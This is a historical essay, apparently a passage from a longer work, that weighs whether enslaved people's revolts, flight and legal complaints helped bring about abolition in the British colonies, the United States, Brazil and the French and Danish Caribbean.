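Resistance may also have affected where merchants bought people. Upper Guinea, the coast from Senegal to western Côte d'Ivoire, supplied only about a tenth of the captives but had 40 per cent of the revolts. Eltis (2007), in *A Brief Overview of the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*, infers that merchants avoided this coast except when demand and prices were high. Richardson, in *Shipboard Revolts, African Authority, and the Transatlantic Slave Trade*, traces the difference in revolts between regions to their politics and economies. *Iberian Dominance* argues that the difference had more to do with how merchants organised the trade, since ships on this coast waited longer and carried fewer captives. If that is right, merchants may have had reasons other than revolts to buy elsewhere.

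However many people resistance kept out of the Atlantic slave trade, it didn't necessarily keep them free. Senegambia, in the north of Upper Guinea, also supplied slaves to the Sahara trade and to local owners, so some of the people the ships did not take probably spent their lives enslaved in Africa.

Shipboard revolts declined before the trade did, which counts against the stronger claim in Taylor's *If We Must Die* that they helped to end it. Fewer than 5 per cent of the 565 recorded acts of resistance date from after 1807, although more than a quarter of all captives left Africa in those years. British patrols had made it dangerous to wait off the coast with captives on board, so traders now held them in stockades on shore until the ship was ready to leave. Crossings also became faster, and far more of the captives were children. The trade reached its highest annual level in 1829, when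 revolts were already rare. According to Eltis, governments finally suppressed it when slave prices were higher than they had ever been.

### Complaints to magistrates

British courts treated the deaths of captives in a shipboard revolt as damage to cargo. In a 1785 case, after 55 captives had died in a revolt on a Bristol ship off Africa, the judges ruled that insurers must pay for those whom the crew had shot or fatally wounded. The insurers owed nothing for those who had drowned or starved themselves in despair when the revolt failed. Pearson and Richardson found no sign in the merchants' private papers that anyone in the business thought of captives as more than goods.

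In the colonies the law was less clear. Enslaved people were property, but they also lived under the king and so might be royal subjects whom his officers had to protect. Mishler's *Improper and Almost Rebellious Conduct* traces this dispute from the late eighteenth century and argues that it became more urgent after 1807. New laws meant to soften slavery promised enslaved people some protection, and changes in procedure encouraged them to go to a magistrate if an owner broke the rules.

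Enslaved people used these laws to bring complaints against owners, managers and overseers for violence, lack of food and the separation of families. By the 1820s they were coming to magistrates publicly and in groups. They were asking an officer of the Crown to intervene between an owner and his legal property, and a magistrate who heard a complaint was treating the person who made it as someone with rights. In Mishler's view, this weakened owners' power and was antislavery in practice, whatever the complainants had intended.

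The cases also produced extensive paperwork, much of which went to London. According to *Improper and Almost Rebellious Conduct*, the Colonial Office cited the files when it criticised colonial slave law, and abolitionists used them to argue for immediate emancipation. The Act of 1833 then settled the dispute by confirming that Parliament and the king had authority over everyone in the British dominions.

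Officials read and used the complaints, which is good evidence that the complaints mattered. Mishler's further claim, that they "prodded Parliament" to pass the Act, is harder to establish, because the files can't show how much longer ministers would have waited without them. The complaints probably did most to discredit amelioration, because they showed how the new protections worked in practice. But in his speech for the Act, Stanley dwelt on reforms that the colonial assemblies had refused to pass, and London would have known about those refusals even if no enslaved person had ever complained to a magistrate.

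Williams (2022), in *Anticipating Freedom*, makes a similar case for Barbados, treating resistance, legal reform and the debate in Britain as parts of one process that led to the Act. This describes the 1820s well, since each influenced the others, but it makes it harder to tell how much resistance contributed by itself.

### The objection from slavery's long history

The title of Marques's first chapter in the debate *Who Abolished Slavery?*, edited by Drescher and Emmer, "Slavery and Resistance: an Old Relationship", points to the most serious objection to treating everyday resistance as a cause of abolition. People had worked slowly, stolen and feigned illness for as long as there had been slaves. Owners and merchants had learned to treat this as an ordinary expense, like disease or bad weather, and owners had gone on making money. From 1780 to 1810, slave ships carried an average of 80,000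 people a year across the Atlantic, and Morgan finds that the slave colonies had never been worth more to Britain than when Parliament banned the trade. If resistance had been making slavery unprofitable, the effect ought to have shown by then.

Most of these acts also had a limited purpose. People feigned illness to get a day's rest, or complained to a magistrate about a flogging to make the floggings stop. Owners could often make such concessions without giving up anything that mattered to them. The planters who gave slaves free time for meeting a quota belonged to a generation that, according to Morgan, worked its slaves harder than any before it. Small concessions may even have prolonged slavery by making it easier to bear.

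Slow work was common in both 1733 and 1833, so the objection is right that it can't explain why Parliament abolished slavery when it did. Permanent escape could help explain the timing of abolition elsewhere, because it rose sharply during the American Civil War and in Brazil just before slavery ended in each country.

Slavery lasted a long time despite resistance, but the steady cost of resistance could still have made the slave trade smaller. If Richardson's estimate is even half right, resistance kept several hundred thousand people off the slave ships. It may also help explain why Europeans built their plantations across the ocean from Africa. According to Behrendt, Eltis and Richardson, Europeans first tried to set up plantations on the Gold Coast, now part of Ghana, but could not keep control there because the workers escaped and the local population rebelled.

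The objection applies less well to legal complaints. These did increase in the decades before 1833, and reached the people deciding what to do about slavery. But much of the increase came from reforms that Britain had introduced under pressure from abolitionists. Enslaved people had the same grievances a century earlier, when Britain had no antislavery movement to make use of them.

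## Mass flight in the American Civil War and in Brazil

Enslaved people had run away for as long as they had resisted by working slowly. For most of slavery's history, owners could tolerate the escapes because they caught many of the people who ran and frightened the rest out of trying. People could escape without defeating anyone, but they needed somewhere to go.

Eighteenth-century Britain offered such a place to the enslaved servants whom merchants, planters and ships' officers brought there from the colonies. In 1772 the judges in Somerset's case ruled that an owner could not force an enslaved person to leave England. Many Britons believed that this ruling freed the enslaved people in Britain, but *Taken Not Given* (Newman 2025) argues that it mostly recognised what had already happened. By then most Black and South Asian people in Britain were free, many of them because they had escaped.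 James Somerset had left his owner, who caught him and put him on a ship bound for Jamaica.

Newman's main evidence is newspaper advertisements for runaways. The number of people advertised rose from 91 in the 1730s to 369 in the 1760s. London was the usual destination. It had a large free Black community, which helped newcomers find paid work, and it had no colonial slave code or patrols. Masters there seldom chased even white servants who left, unless the servants had stolen something.

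The advertisements don't show whether escapes succeeded, and part of the rise may reflect the arrival of more enslaved people. The Somerset ruling may also have mattered more than Newman allows. In London the number of advertisements fell from 327 in the 1760s to 125 in the 1770s and 19 in the 1780s, perhaps because few people were left to escape, but perhaps also because owners no longer expected to get anyone back. Joseph Knight, enslaved in Scotland, read about the ruling in a newspaper, concluded that he was free too, and won his case in 1778. Still, most of these people were household servants, and no British industry depended on them. Flight from plantations threatened owners much more.

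### Fort Monroe and the "contrabands"

On 23 May 1861, six weeks into the American Civil War, three enslaved men reached Fort Monroe, a Union post on the coast of Virginia. The House Divided Project names them as Frank Baker, Shepard Mallory and James Townsend. Their owner, a Confederate colonel, was about to send them south to work for his army. When a Confederate officer came to reclaim them under the Fugitive Slave Act, the Union commander, Benjamin Butler, replied that the act did not apply to a foreign country, "which Virginia claimed to be" (Butler's report, quoted in Civil War Months' *Contraband of War*, 2021). He kept the men as "contraband of war", meaning enemy property that an army may seize, and put them to work.

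Others had sought refuge in March at Fort Pickens in Florida, another federal fort in a seceded state, but Butler was the first Union commander to refuse to send fugitives back. The main difference between the two cases was that the war had not yet started in March.

News of his decision spread quickly. A newspaper report of the time, Dickinson College's *Carrying the War into Africa Sure Enough*, records eleven more arrivals the next day, forty the day after and then a hundred. By July over nine hundred people were with Butler, according to the introduction to *Benjamin Butler's Report on the Contrabands of War*.

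Butler could call a labourer contraband because the enemy would otherwise use his labour, but this reasoning did not apply to small children. Whole families were coming in, and Butler admitted in his letter of 27 May that he was "in the utmost doubt what to do" (Freedmen and Southern Society Project, *Commander of the Department of Virginia to the General-in-Chief of the Army*). Twelve of the arrivals had escaped from building a Confederate battery that had fired on his troops that morning. He thought the enemy would have needed weeks longer to build it without enslaved workers. He decided to employ the adults who could work, feed everyone, and ask Washington about the rest. His superiors had already approved his decision to keep the first three men.

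Henry Halleck, by contrast, kept fugitives out of his lines in Missouri, and several other generals let owners search their camps and take people away. President Lincoln maintained that he was fighting only to preserve the Union. The American Social History Project's *Background Essay on Who Freed the Slaves?* explains that he was afraid of losing the four slave states that had stayed on his side.

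Congress's first Confiscation Act, of August 1861, ended owners' claims to people they had put to work for the Confederate forces. In March 1862 Congress forbade Union officers to return any fugitives. The second Confiscation Act, that July, freed people who escaped to Union lines from owners supporting the rebellion. Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation of 1 January 1863 declared that everyone enslaved in the areas still in revolt was free, though the Union army could not yet reach most of them.

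Historians commonly estimate that about half a million people came within Union lines during the war, or roughly one in eight of the nearly four million enslaved in 1860. The total is rough because the army kept poor records and many people came within its lines only when it advanced to where they lived. Service figures give the estimate some support, since about 190,000 Black men served as soldiers and sailors and a larger number worked for the army as labourers. These figures include some people from the free North and count some people twice, because they were labourers and soldiers at different times, but they also leave out most of the women, children and old people in the camps.

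### Du Bois's general strike

The historian and sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois gave the boldest account of what these people achieved. In *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), he argued that they had carried out a general strike that "decided the war".

His argument starts from the Confederacy's plans. In 1861 an Alabama newspaper calculated that the seceding states could raise an army of 600,000 from a white population of only five million, because enslaved people would keep growing food while the white men were away. Each worker who fled therefore weakened the Confederate economy, and most who reached the Union army worked or fought for it.

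Du Bois knew that nobody had called this strike and that the strikers issued no demands. He writes that nine-tenths of the enslaved could not read and most lived on isolated plantations, so any mass movement had to develop slowly. They waited until they could see that Northern troops "would not or could not" send runaways back, and that their owners might lose the war. Then they left in the way runaways always had. The word "strike" fits the economic effect of these departures better than the way they happened. It also applies only loosely to the majority, who did not reach Union lines. Some of them worked less or ignored orders once the overseer had gone to war, but many went on growing the food that the Confederate army ate.

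The claim that the departures "decided the war" is hard to prove, though Lincoln came close to agreeing with it. In the summer of 1864 he told wavering Republicans that "no human power can subdue this rebellion without using the Emancipation lever". He was defending an unpopular policy, so he had reason to exaggerate its military value. But he kept the policy even though he expected to lose the election because of it.

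### Berlin and McPherson on who freed the slaves

The historian Ira Berlin and his fellow editors at the Freedmen and Southern Society Project made a narrower claim that is easier to test. They called the enslaved "the prime movers in securing their own liberty" because fugitives forced the government to face a question it had hoped to avoid. An officer with a fugitive in his camp had to either return that person to an enemy or accept that the person was no longer a slave. Officers asked Washington what to do, and Congress and then Lincoln had to answer.

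Butler's letters are strong evidence for the first step. He had no policy on fugitives until three arrived, and within four days the arrival of families had made his new policy inadequate. The later steps are less clear, because Congress had other reasons to act. Eric Foner notes in an article for the British Academy that abolitionists and radical Republicans pressed for action against slavery almost from the start of the war.

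McPherson (1995), in *Who Freed the Slaves?*, accepts that flight mattered but thinks the traditional answer, Lincoln, is closer to the truth. He argues that emancipation could not have happened without the war. In more than two centuries every slave insurrection in North America had failed, and in 1860 slavery was more profitable and more firmly established than ever. War came because Lincoln won the presidency as an opponent of slavery, refused to compromise over its expansion, and would not give up Fort Sumter. McPherson thinks William Seward, Lincoln's main rival for the Republican nomination, would probably have given up the fort.

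Too many people pass this test. The war also could not have happened without the secessionists, and Du Bois opens his chapter by remarking that Edmund Ruffin freed the slaves when he fired on Fort Sumter, though he did not intend to. If Ruffin was necessary but deserves no credit, then showing that Lincoln was necessary does not settle how much credit he or the fugitives deserve.

McPherson's argument about recapture is much stronger. Confederate troops in places held back the movement toward freedom, which Berlin's side of the debate sometimes describes as unstoppable. When a Union army had to withdraw from Alabama and Tennessee in the autumn of 1862, many fugitives followed it as far as Kentucky, where local whites seized and sold them. Robert E. Lee's army captured dozens of Black people in Pennsylvania in 1863 and sent them south into slavery. Berlin and his co-editors concede that any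 Union retreat could put people back in bondage. Berlin (2012), in his *Introduction*, also ties emancipation to "the military defeat of the world's most powerful slaveholding class".

Escape gave people freedom only while the Union army held the area, and most enslaved people never escaped. They became free when Union troops arrived or the Confederacy collapsed, and the Thirteenth Amendment made their freedom permanent in December 1865. McPherson is right that this depended on Union victory and on Lincoln's re-election in 1864, since the Democrats were campaigning for a peace that would have left slavery in place.

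But Lincoln's conduct in that election also supports Berlin's argument. When Republicans urged him to drop emancipation so that peace talks could begin, he answered that some 130,000 Black soldiers and sailors were fighting in return for a promise of freedom, and that "the promise being made, must be kept". Many of those men had fled from their owners, and their service made it harder for the government to abandon emancipation.

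Flight probably helped turn a war for the Union into a war against slavery earlier than Lincoln had intended. The radicals would have argued for emancipation as a weapon of war even without the fugitives, but it would have been much less effective if enslaved people had been unwilling to leave their owners. By the summer of 1862, when Lincoln decided on emancipation, they had been fleeing for a year. If the war had ended in a quick Union victory in the spring of 1862, as many Northerners expected, slavery would very likely have survived, with most of the fugitives back on their plantations.

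### The São Paulo departures of 1887

Enslaved people in Brazil had no invading army to run to. In most of the country, slavery had been shrinking for years before they fled in large numbers. The census of 1872 counted about 1.5 million enslaved people, and in 1887 owners registered only about 720,000. Flight accounts for a small part of this fall. An 1871 law had freed children born to enslaved women from then on, so births no longer replaced the enslaved people who died. Owners also freed many people individually, the northern province of Ceará ended slavery in 1884, and a national law of 1885 provided for freeing those over sixty.

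In São Paulo, though, slavery had recently been growing. *Slavery in the age of emancipation* (2011) describes an internal trade that moved more than 200,000 people from the declining plantations of the north-east to the coffee region. *The end of slavery in Brazil* (Seyler and Silve, 2022) reports that the enslaved population in the newer coffee districts of São Paulo rose by 45 per cent between 1873 and 1882, while it fell almost everywhere else. Planters who bought these workers in the 1870s did not expect to lose them in the following decade.

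Large groups began walking off plantations in the province of São Paulo in 1887. In late 1886, parliament had abolished flogging as a legal punishment for slaves, which weakened one of the main threats that kept them at work. Antônio Bento, a former magistrate in the city of São Paulo, led an abolitionist network known as the *caifazes*, whose members went secretly onto plantations and urged people to leave. Railway workers hid fugitives on trains. Many fugitives headed for the port of Santos, where local abolitionists had already nearly ended slavery and thousands of fugitives lived in a settlement called Jabaquara. Bento's network also found some of them paid work with other planters, who needed workers for the coffee harvest and asked few questions.

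The planters called for troops. The soldiers hunted fugitives reluctantly, and in October 1887 the officers' Military Club, headed by Marshal Deodoro da Fonseca, petitioned Princess Isabel, the regent, to stop using soldiers for this work. The police alone could not bring back so many people.

Many planters then gave up, and Seyler and Silve report that they freed about 100,000 people in the first months of 1888. By then slavery was nearly extinct in the province, and the coffee crop had hardly suffered. In May the lower house passed a bill of two short articles abolishing slavery at once. Only nine deputies voted against it, eight of them from Rio de Janeiro. The Senate passed it too, and Isabel signed it on 13 May. In São Paulo the law mostly confirmed what had already happened, but it freed several hundred thousand people in other provinces, including Rio de Janeiro.

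European immigration is another possible explanation for the planters' change of mind. The number of immigrants arriving in São Paulo rose from 6,500 in 1885 to 32,000 in 1887 and 90,000 in 1888, and a planter who could hire Italians had less need of slaves. The effects of immigration and flight are hard to separate, since the provincial elite was recruiting immigrants partly because it expected slavery to end. But immigration alone does not explain why planters freed their slaves so quickly. The largest group of immigrants arrived in 1888, and planters were already freeing people by the thousand in the first months of that year. If their workers had not been leaving, they could have waited a little longer for replacements.

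### What the roll-call votes show

Seyler and Silve try to separate the two explanations using deputies' votes. They took all thirteen recorded votes on emancipation in the lower house between 1884 and 1888 and matched each deputy to one of the 122 districts. They compared districts within the same province on the same vote, allowing for differences such as the deputy's party, the local soil and the share of people enslaved.

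Their study tests two ideas about forced labour that economists long treated as rivals. The first is that landowners gain most from coercion when workers are scarce, because free workers would then be expensive. If so, the arrival of immigrants should have made planters more willing to give up slavery. The second is that scarce workers have better places to run to, which makes coercion expensive. Seyler and Silve measured the chance of escape by the land belonging to *quilombos* (settlements that runaways had founded in the backlands) and the distance to the nearest one.

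| Difference between two districts | Where | Change in the chance of a vote for emancipation |
|---|---|---|
| Foreigners 4 percentage points more of the population | All Brazil | +14 points |
| Foreigners 6 percentage points more of the population | South-east | +23 points |
| 20 km² more quilombo land | Districts where half the people were enslaved | +6 points |
| Nearest quilombo 29 km closer | Districts where half the people were enslaved | +3 points |
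| 17 km² more quilombo land | South-east | +6 points |

The third row describes an extreme case. The enslaved share of the population was about 15 per cent in the average district and 54 per cent in the highest. In Seyler and Silve's equation, each extra square kilometre of quilombo land changes the chance of a vote for emancipation by −0.0011 + 0.0085 × *s*, where *s* is the enslaved share. With *s* at 0.5, twenty square kilometres add about six percentage points. With *s* at 0.15, they add about a third of a point, effectively nothing. Seyler and Silve expected this pattern, since escape routes should matter only where many people had reason to escape. The result for the south-east is more useful because it describes the whole coffee region rather than a hypothetical district.

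A slave owner might vote to end slavery even if it raised his own costs, because it could raise his competitors' costs more. Brazil grew most of the world's coffee, so a planter's main competitors were other Brazilian planters. In a textbook market with two producers whose costs per bag are *c*₁ and *c*₂, the first producer's profit is (*a* − 2*c*₁ + *c*₂)²/9, where *a* is the strength of demand. In an invented example where *a* is 10 and both costs are 1, each producer earns a profit of 9. If abolition raises the first producer's cost to 2 and the second's to 4, the first earns about 11 and the second less than 2. A São Paulo planter who had immigrants, and whose slaves were leaving anyway, might be in the first producer's position, while an indebted planter in Rio de Janeiro with neither immigrants nor savings would be in the second's. The votes of May 1888 fit this pattern, though no planter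 is on record as making this calculation.

Both main results have weaknesses. The figures for foreigners come from the census of 1890, two years after abolition, so some of the immigrants may have gone to places where planters had already turned against slavery. To deal with this, Seyler and Silve predict each district's immigrants from the religions of the foreigners who lived there earlier, and get almost the same answer. But once they allow for the number of foreigners in 1872, the districts for which they predict more immigrants actually had fewer. The opposite should happen if newcomers followed earlier migrants, so the check is less reassuring. The highest share of foreigners was also in the city of Rio de Janeiro, where few of them can have replaced coffee workers.

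The measure of escape is even more indirect. It uses quilombos that the Brazilian state has certified in modern times, most of which were founded by runaways before the nineteenth century. Jabaquara, which the city of Santos later absorbed, probably isn't among them. The measure therefore shows where the land had long made hiding easy, but is weak evidence of where people went in 1887. Seyler and Silve check their result using rugged terrain, as Leon-Ablan did for the British votes of 1833, but they combine it with travel time from the provincial capital. The result holds up, which supports the idea that planters cared about the cost of preventing escapes. It doesn't show how much the departures of 1887 mattered, because it compares districts on the same vote, and those departures could have alarmed deputies from every district.

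### Refuge and enforcement

Quilombos, which gave runaways a refuge, had existed in Brazil since the sixteenth century, and slavery survived alongside them for some three hundred years. Governments were willing to send soldiers against them, and in 1694 colonial troops destroyed the largest, Palmares. The northern United States also offered some refuge before 1861, but it was far from most plantations, and federal law required the return of fugitives who reached it. In both countries, escape threatened slavery itself only when the people responsible for returning fugitives stopped doing so.

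Butler and the Brazilian officers had different reasons for refusing to return fugitives. Butler could easily have handed back the three men, but their owner was his enemy. The Brazilian officers were not fighting the planters, but many considered slave-hunting beneath them, and abolitionist feeling had spread through the towns where they lived. The fugitives did not create their chance to escape by themselves in either case.

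But they did make it wider. One officer could decide to send back three people, but returning thousands required guards, transport and somewhere to hold them, which neither a wartime general nor a provincial police force could spare. As more people left, those who followed were less likely to be caught. By early 1888, a São Paulo planter whose workers had gone could often replace them only by paying wages, sometimes to people who had just left a neighbour's plantation.

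## Why most slave revolts did not lead to abolition

In 73 BC the gladiator Spartacus and about seventy others broke out of a training school at Capua, in southern Italy. Tens of thousands of enslaved people joined them, and they beat several Roman armies before Marcus Crassus destroyed their force two years later. In southern Iraq, enslaved East Africans called the Zanj rose against the Abbasid caliphate in 869. They sacked the port of Basra, took slaves themselves and held out until 883. Neither revolt led anyone to abolish slavery, though few revolts in the Americas were as large or lasted as long.

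### The argument from two thousand years of revolt

Marques argues that slow work, escape and revolt had gone on for thousands of years, so they can't explain why so many states abolished slavery between the 1780s and the 1880s. The political scientist Larry Arnhart, who summarises the argument in *Slaves Did Not Abolish Slavery* (2017), puts it as the logical rule that a constant cannot explain a variable. For Marques, the new cause was the idea that nobody at all should be a slave, which spread after about 1750.

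Marques uses the older revolts to challenge Schmidt, who holds that Africans taken to the Americas from the late fifteenth century onwards were fighting to end slavery. She counts poisonings, suicides, infanticides and even daily survival as part of that fight. Marques asks why it should have begun only then. If rebels in antiquity were attacking slavery as an institution, Schmidt has to explain why abolition did not follow. If they were only trying to get free, she has to explain why people who did the same things in the Caribbean had a different purpose. He adds that the evidence about rebels' purposes is often bad, because interrogators generally got confessions about slave conspiracies by torture and whites probably invented some of the plots.

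Many rebels seem to have wanted freedom only for themselves and the people close to them. Jamaica's Maroons, communities of escaped people whom the British had failed to defeat, made peace in 1739 on terms that required them to return later runaways. The Marxist historian Eugene Genovese argues in *From Rebellion to Revolution* (1979) that revolts before the late eighteenth century "sought escape and autonomy", and that rebels took up abolition only as part of the democratic revolutions of that time. Even Ira Berlin, who dismisses Marques's thesis in *The Long Emancipation* (2015), accepts that hardly anyone before the late eighteenth century could picture a society without slaves, as Arnhart points out.

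These motives are evidence against the claim that the enslaved were the first abolitionists, but much weaker evidence against the claim that resistance caused abolition, because acts can have unintended effects. Most of the people who walked off the São Paulo plantations in 1887 were probably thinking of their own freedom, but they still helped end slavery in the province.

Marques says that most emancipation laws did not follow a slave revolt, and that Schmidt hides this by considering only five countries' colonies. Even in those colonies, abolition did not always come soon after a revolt. The French decree of 1794 and the British Act of 1833 came within three years of large revolts, but the Dutch abolished slavery in their Caribbean colonies in 1863, nearly seventy years after the great revolt on Curaçao. Chile, which Schmidt does not include, abolished slavery in 1823 without any large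 slave revolt, though enslaved men had served in its war of independence.

According to Arnhart, Marques finds only two revolts of medium size or larger in the United States between 1800 and 1831, and none from 1832 to 1865. The American historian Herbert Aptheker counted about 250 in the whole history of American slavery. His total includes conspiracies and uprisings of as few as ten people, so the counts differ partly because the two men define a revolt differently.

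### Replies to Marques

Drescher and Emmer printed ten commentaries alongside Marques's essay, including chapters by Geggus and Blackburn, who disagree about Haiti's effect abroad. Marques had subtitled his essay "An Overinterpretation", and the Caribbean historian Hilary Beckles called it "A Misinterpretation" in the title of his commentary. Beckles has written elsewhere of an "ethos of self-emancipation" among the enslaved, and the St Vincent newspaper Searchlight (2007) quotes his view that antislavery did more than sugar to unify the Caribbean. If he is right, wanting to be free was itself a form of antislavery, and the only form available to people who could not petition a parliament.

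Hazareesingh's *Daring to be Free* (2025) makes the fullest recent case for resistance. He calls the enslaved "the true abolitionists" and points out that many white campaigners wanted to end only the slave trade and opposed immediate emancipation. He also thinks Genovese drew too sharp a line between early and late revolts. In his reading, some early rebels had universal aims, and rebels in nineteenth-century Cuba and Brazil still drew on African traditions. Above all, he wants historians to judge resistance by more than whether it overthrew slavery. Bands of escaped people, for example, forced colonial powers to give up farming large areas.

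Like Schmidt, Hazareesingh defines resistance very broadly, including warfare, infanticide and myth-making, so Marques's objection to grouping unlike things together applies to him too. Hazareesingh cites the French historian Frédéric Régent, who prefers a narrower definition limited to acts that materially damaged production, such as strikes, sabotage and escape.

It is also unclear how strong a causal claim Hazareesingh is making. Penguin's page for *Daring to be Free* calls resistance "the driving force for change", but his introduction is more careful and says that the book is not a history of emancipation. He compares the rebels to the Resistance in the Second World War, a small minority who did not defeat Germany but gathered intelligence, carried out sabotage and preserved national dignity. Allied armies drove the Germans out, so the comparison leaves room for Marques to argue that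 something else ended slavery. In a hostile review from December 2025, StrategyPage's *Book Review*, the historian Jeremy Black objects that Hazareesingh neglects the other causes of slavery's decline. His example is Brazil, where the decline began well before abolition. This is a fair point, since the number of people enslaved there had halved before the mass departures of 1887.

Marques's test for causation is too strict. He looks for revolts that were necessary or sufficient for an emancipation law, and seldom finds one. But a revolt may well have helped cause a particular law even if it wasn't enough on its own and other laws passed without revolts. The argument that revolts were too constant to explain abolition has the same flaw. If revolts had occurred for years before abolition, another change may explain the timing, but revolts could still have been a cause, just as a spark can start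 a barn fire that happens only after a drought.

Resistance was not quite constant either. *Slave uprisings in french colonies*, from the French national library (BnF), reports that resistance in the Caribbean peaked in the 1790s, when the slave trade was at its height and news of the English antislavery movement was arriving. This supports Marques as much as his critics, because it suggests that abolitionism was a cause of some revolts, as it was in Jamaica in 1831. A comparison with another revolt of 1831 helps show which circumstances allowed a revolt to contribute to abolition.

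### Virginia after Nat Turner

In August 1831 Nat Turner, an enslaved preacher in Southampton County, Virginia, led a small band from farm to farm at night. They killed 57 white people, mostly women and children, according to Kuypers's *The January 1832 Debate on Slavery in Virginia*. Bunk's *The Birthplace of American Slavery Debated Abolishing it* reports that whites then rounded up and killed more than 120 black people.

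Hundreds of white Virginians petitioned the legislature to end slavery, and Governor John Floyd privately committed himself to ending it. About 470,000 people, almost 40 per cent of the state's population, were enslaved. Virginia had long sold enslaved people to states further south, but Georgia and Louisiana were now closing their markets for fear of revolt, so whites expected the black population to grow faster than their own. William Goode, a defender of slavery, tried to stop the House of Delegates from debating emancipation, but Thomas Jefferson's grandson moved an amendment that opened the subject, and the delegates debated it publicly for two weeks.

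On 25 January 1832, the House rejected a motion to postpone the question indefinitely by 71 votes to 60, according to the House journal, reprinted in Nat Turner Project's *General Assembly Vote, January 25, 1832*. It then voted 73 to 58 against declaring it "expedient to adopt some legislative enactments for the abolition of slavery". The two lists of names show that thirteen delegates voted against both postponement and legislation. If eight of them had supported legislation, that motion would have passed.

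A revolt by a few dozen people brought Virginia, the largest slave state in the Union, within eight votes of declaring for abolition, closer than it had ever come before. But the declaration would not have freed anyone at once. Most of its supporters wanted gradual abolition, and Jefferson's grandson wanted to settle the freed people in Liberia.

The delegates resolved instead to do nothing about slavery and to concentrate on removing free black people from the state. In March, the same fear that had produced the motion for abolition led the legislature to tighten the slave code. The new act, which the Nat Turner Project reprints, forbade any black person, enslaved or free, to preach or hold a meeting, under penalty of up to 39 lashes. It also took guns away from free black people. A black person who twice circulated writing that urged revolt could be hanged, while a white person who did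 so paid a fine.

White Jamaicans, like white Virginians, responded to revolt with hangings and attacks on black religious meetings. The Jamaican Assembly would never have voted for abolition either, but Parliament could overrule it, and few members of Parliament had money in the sugar colonies by then. Parliament could also compensate the owners out of taxes that fell mostly on other people, whereas Virginia would have had to raise the money by taxing the slaveholders themselves.

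The votes within Virginia show the same pattern. Support for legislation was strongest in the west of the state, where few people owned slaves. Charles Faulkner, a western delegate, told the House that his constituents feared planters would bring slaves over the mountains as their other markets closed. Slave ownership doesn't fully explain the votes, since Kuypers finds that many slave owners voted for emancipation.

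The two cases differ in other ways that might matter as much. Turner's men killed whole families, while the far more numerous Jamaican rebels killed few whites and mainly burned buildings, which made it easier for a distant public to take their side. Virginia also had no campaigner like William Knibb, no organization like the Agency Committee and far fewer petitioners. With only two cases and this many differences, nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

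### Martinique and St Croix in 1848

In 1848 two governors each declared slavery over within days of a revolt. Their governments in Europe had already decided to end it, so these cases show that a revolt could speed up a planned abolition.

France's decision to abolish slavery in 1848 owed little to slave revolt. Jennings's *Slavery Emancipation* (2004) describes the French antislavery movement as a small society of notables with little public support, facing a government that was deep in debt and opposed to any reform. Jennings thinks slavery would have lasted several more years if the revolution of February 1848 had not overthrown that government. The new government included several long-standing abolitionists. On 3 March one of their allies, Victor Schoelcher, persuaded the minister for the colonies not to leave abolition to a future assembly. A decree of 27 April promised freedom to all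 the slaves in the French colonies, almost 250,000 people, two months after it reached each colony.

In Martinique people did not wait for the French abolition decree to arrive. On 22 May the authorities fired on a large demonstration, killing some 65 to 70 slaves. The demonstrators burned houses in the town of Saint-Pierre, killing 34 settlers. The next day the governor proclaimed emancipation, and four days later the governor of Guadeloupe did the same for fear of a similar rising. In French Guiana, where there was no unrest, slavery lasted until 10 August, so the rising brought emancipation to Martinique perhaps eleven weeks earlier. Slavery lasted until 20 December in Réunion, which also stayed quiet, but most of the extra delay was probably the time the decree took to reach the Indian Ocean.

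These dates count against Schmidt's claim that a rising precipitated every emancipation decree. The rising in Martinique came 25 days after the decree, though it did precipitate the governor's proclamation, a separate and lesser measure.

In the Danish West Indies, now the US Virgin Islands, a revolt gained much more. Denmark had ruled in 1847 that slavery would end over twelve years, beginning with newborns, and according to the National Museum of Denmark many of the enslaved feared they would not live to see it. News of Martinique reached St Croix in June 1848. On 2 July crowds from the plantations marched on the town of Frederiksted and threatened to burn it. The museum says several hundred people gathered, while the St. John Historical Society's *John Gottliff* says several thousand. According to Caribbean Focus, the crowd grew from hundreds to thousands over the course of a day, which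 would explain the difference.

The next day Governor Peter von Scholten declared everyone in the three islands free. There had been hardly any violence, partly because one of the leaders, John Gottliff, known as General Buddhoe, held the crowd back. Von Scholten acted against his government's timetable and, according to the St. John Historical Society, against his own intentions, with thousands of people outside demanding freedom, though Danes have tended to credit him with granting it. Adults who would have stayed enslaved until 1859 became free eleven years early. Apart from Haiti, there is no clearer example of a revolt that forced emancipation.

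Both governors knew that slavery was going to end anyway. Von Scholten would have taken a much greater risk if Copenhagen had meant to keep the people he freed enslaved for good. It might then have sent troops to reverse his decision.

### Three conditions compared

Three conditions seem to have affected whether a revolt led to abolition. The first, suggested by the comparison of Jamaica with Virginia, is whether the people who made the decision owned slaves. The second, suggested by Marques's argument, is whether there was an organised antislavery movement. The third, suggested by Saint-Domingue and the American Civil War, is war or division among the rulers. The table compares the main cases on all three.

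| Revolt or mass flight | Did abolition follow? | Most decision-makers owned no slaves | Organised antislavery movement | War or division among the rulers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spartacus, 73–71 BC | No | No | No | Yes |
| Zanj, 869–883 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Saint-Domingue, 1791 | In 1793–94 | Yes | Small | Yes |
| Barbados, 1816 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Demerara, 1823 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
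| Virginia, 1831 | No | No | Weak | Partly |
| Jamaica, 1831 | In 1833 | Yes | Strong | Partly |
| Martinique, 1848 | Next day | Yes | Small | Yes |
| St Croix, 1848 | Next day | Yes | Small | Yes |
| Confederate states, 1861–65 | In 1865 | Yes, in the Union | Yes | Yes |
| São Paulo, 1887 | In 1888 | Partly | Yes | No |

War and division gave rebels time but were not enough to end slavery. Rome was fighting in Spain and Asia Minor during Spartacus's revolt in Italy, and soldiers had killed three caliphs in the decade before the Zanj revolt. Both governments recovered, and they restored slavery because nobody in either place was proposing to abolish it.

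An antislavery movement of some kind existed in every case from 1791 onwards, and in neither of the earlier ones. This is good evidence for Marques's main point, but it doesn't explain the differences among the later cases. Britain's movement in 1823 was much larger than France's in 1848, yet slavery continued for ten more years after the Demerara revolt.

The closest thing to a requirement for abolition was that the decision-makers did not own slaves. This was true in every case where abolition followed, with the partial exception of Brazil, where planters sat in parliament but slaveholding had become much less common. It was also true when revolts in Barbados and Demerara failed, but Britain was then at peace and its government was secure. The pattern that best fits the table is that abolition followed when rulers did not depend on slavery and were also at war or divided. Such rulers had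 less to lose from abolition and fewer soldiers available to enforce slavery.

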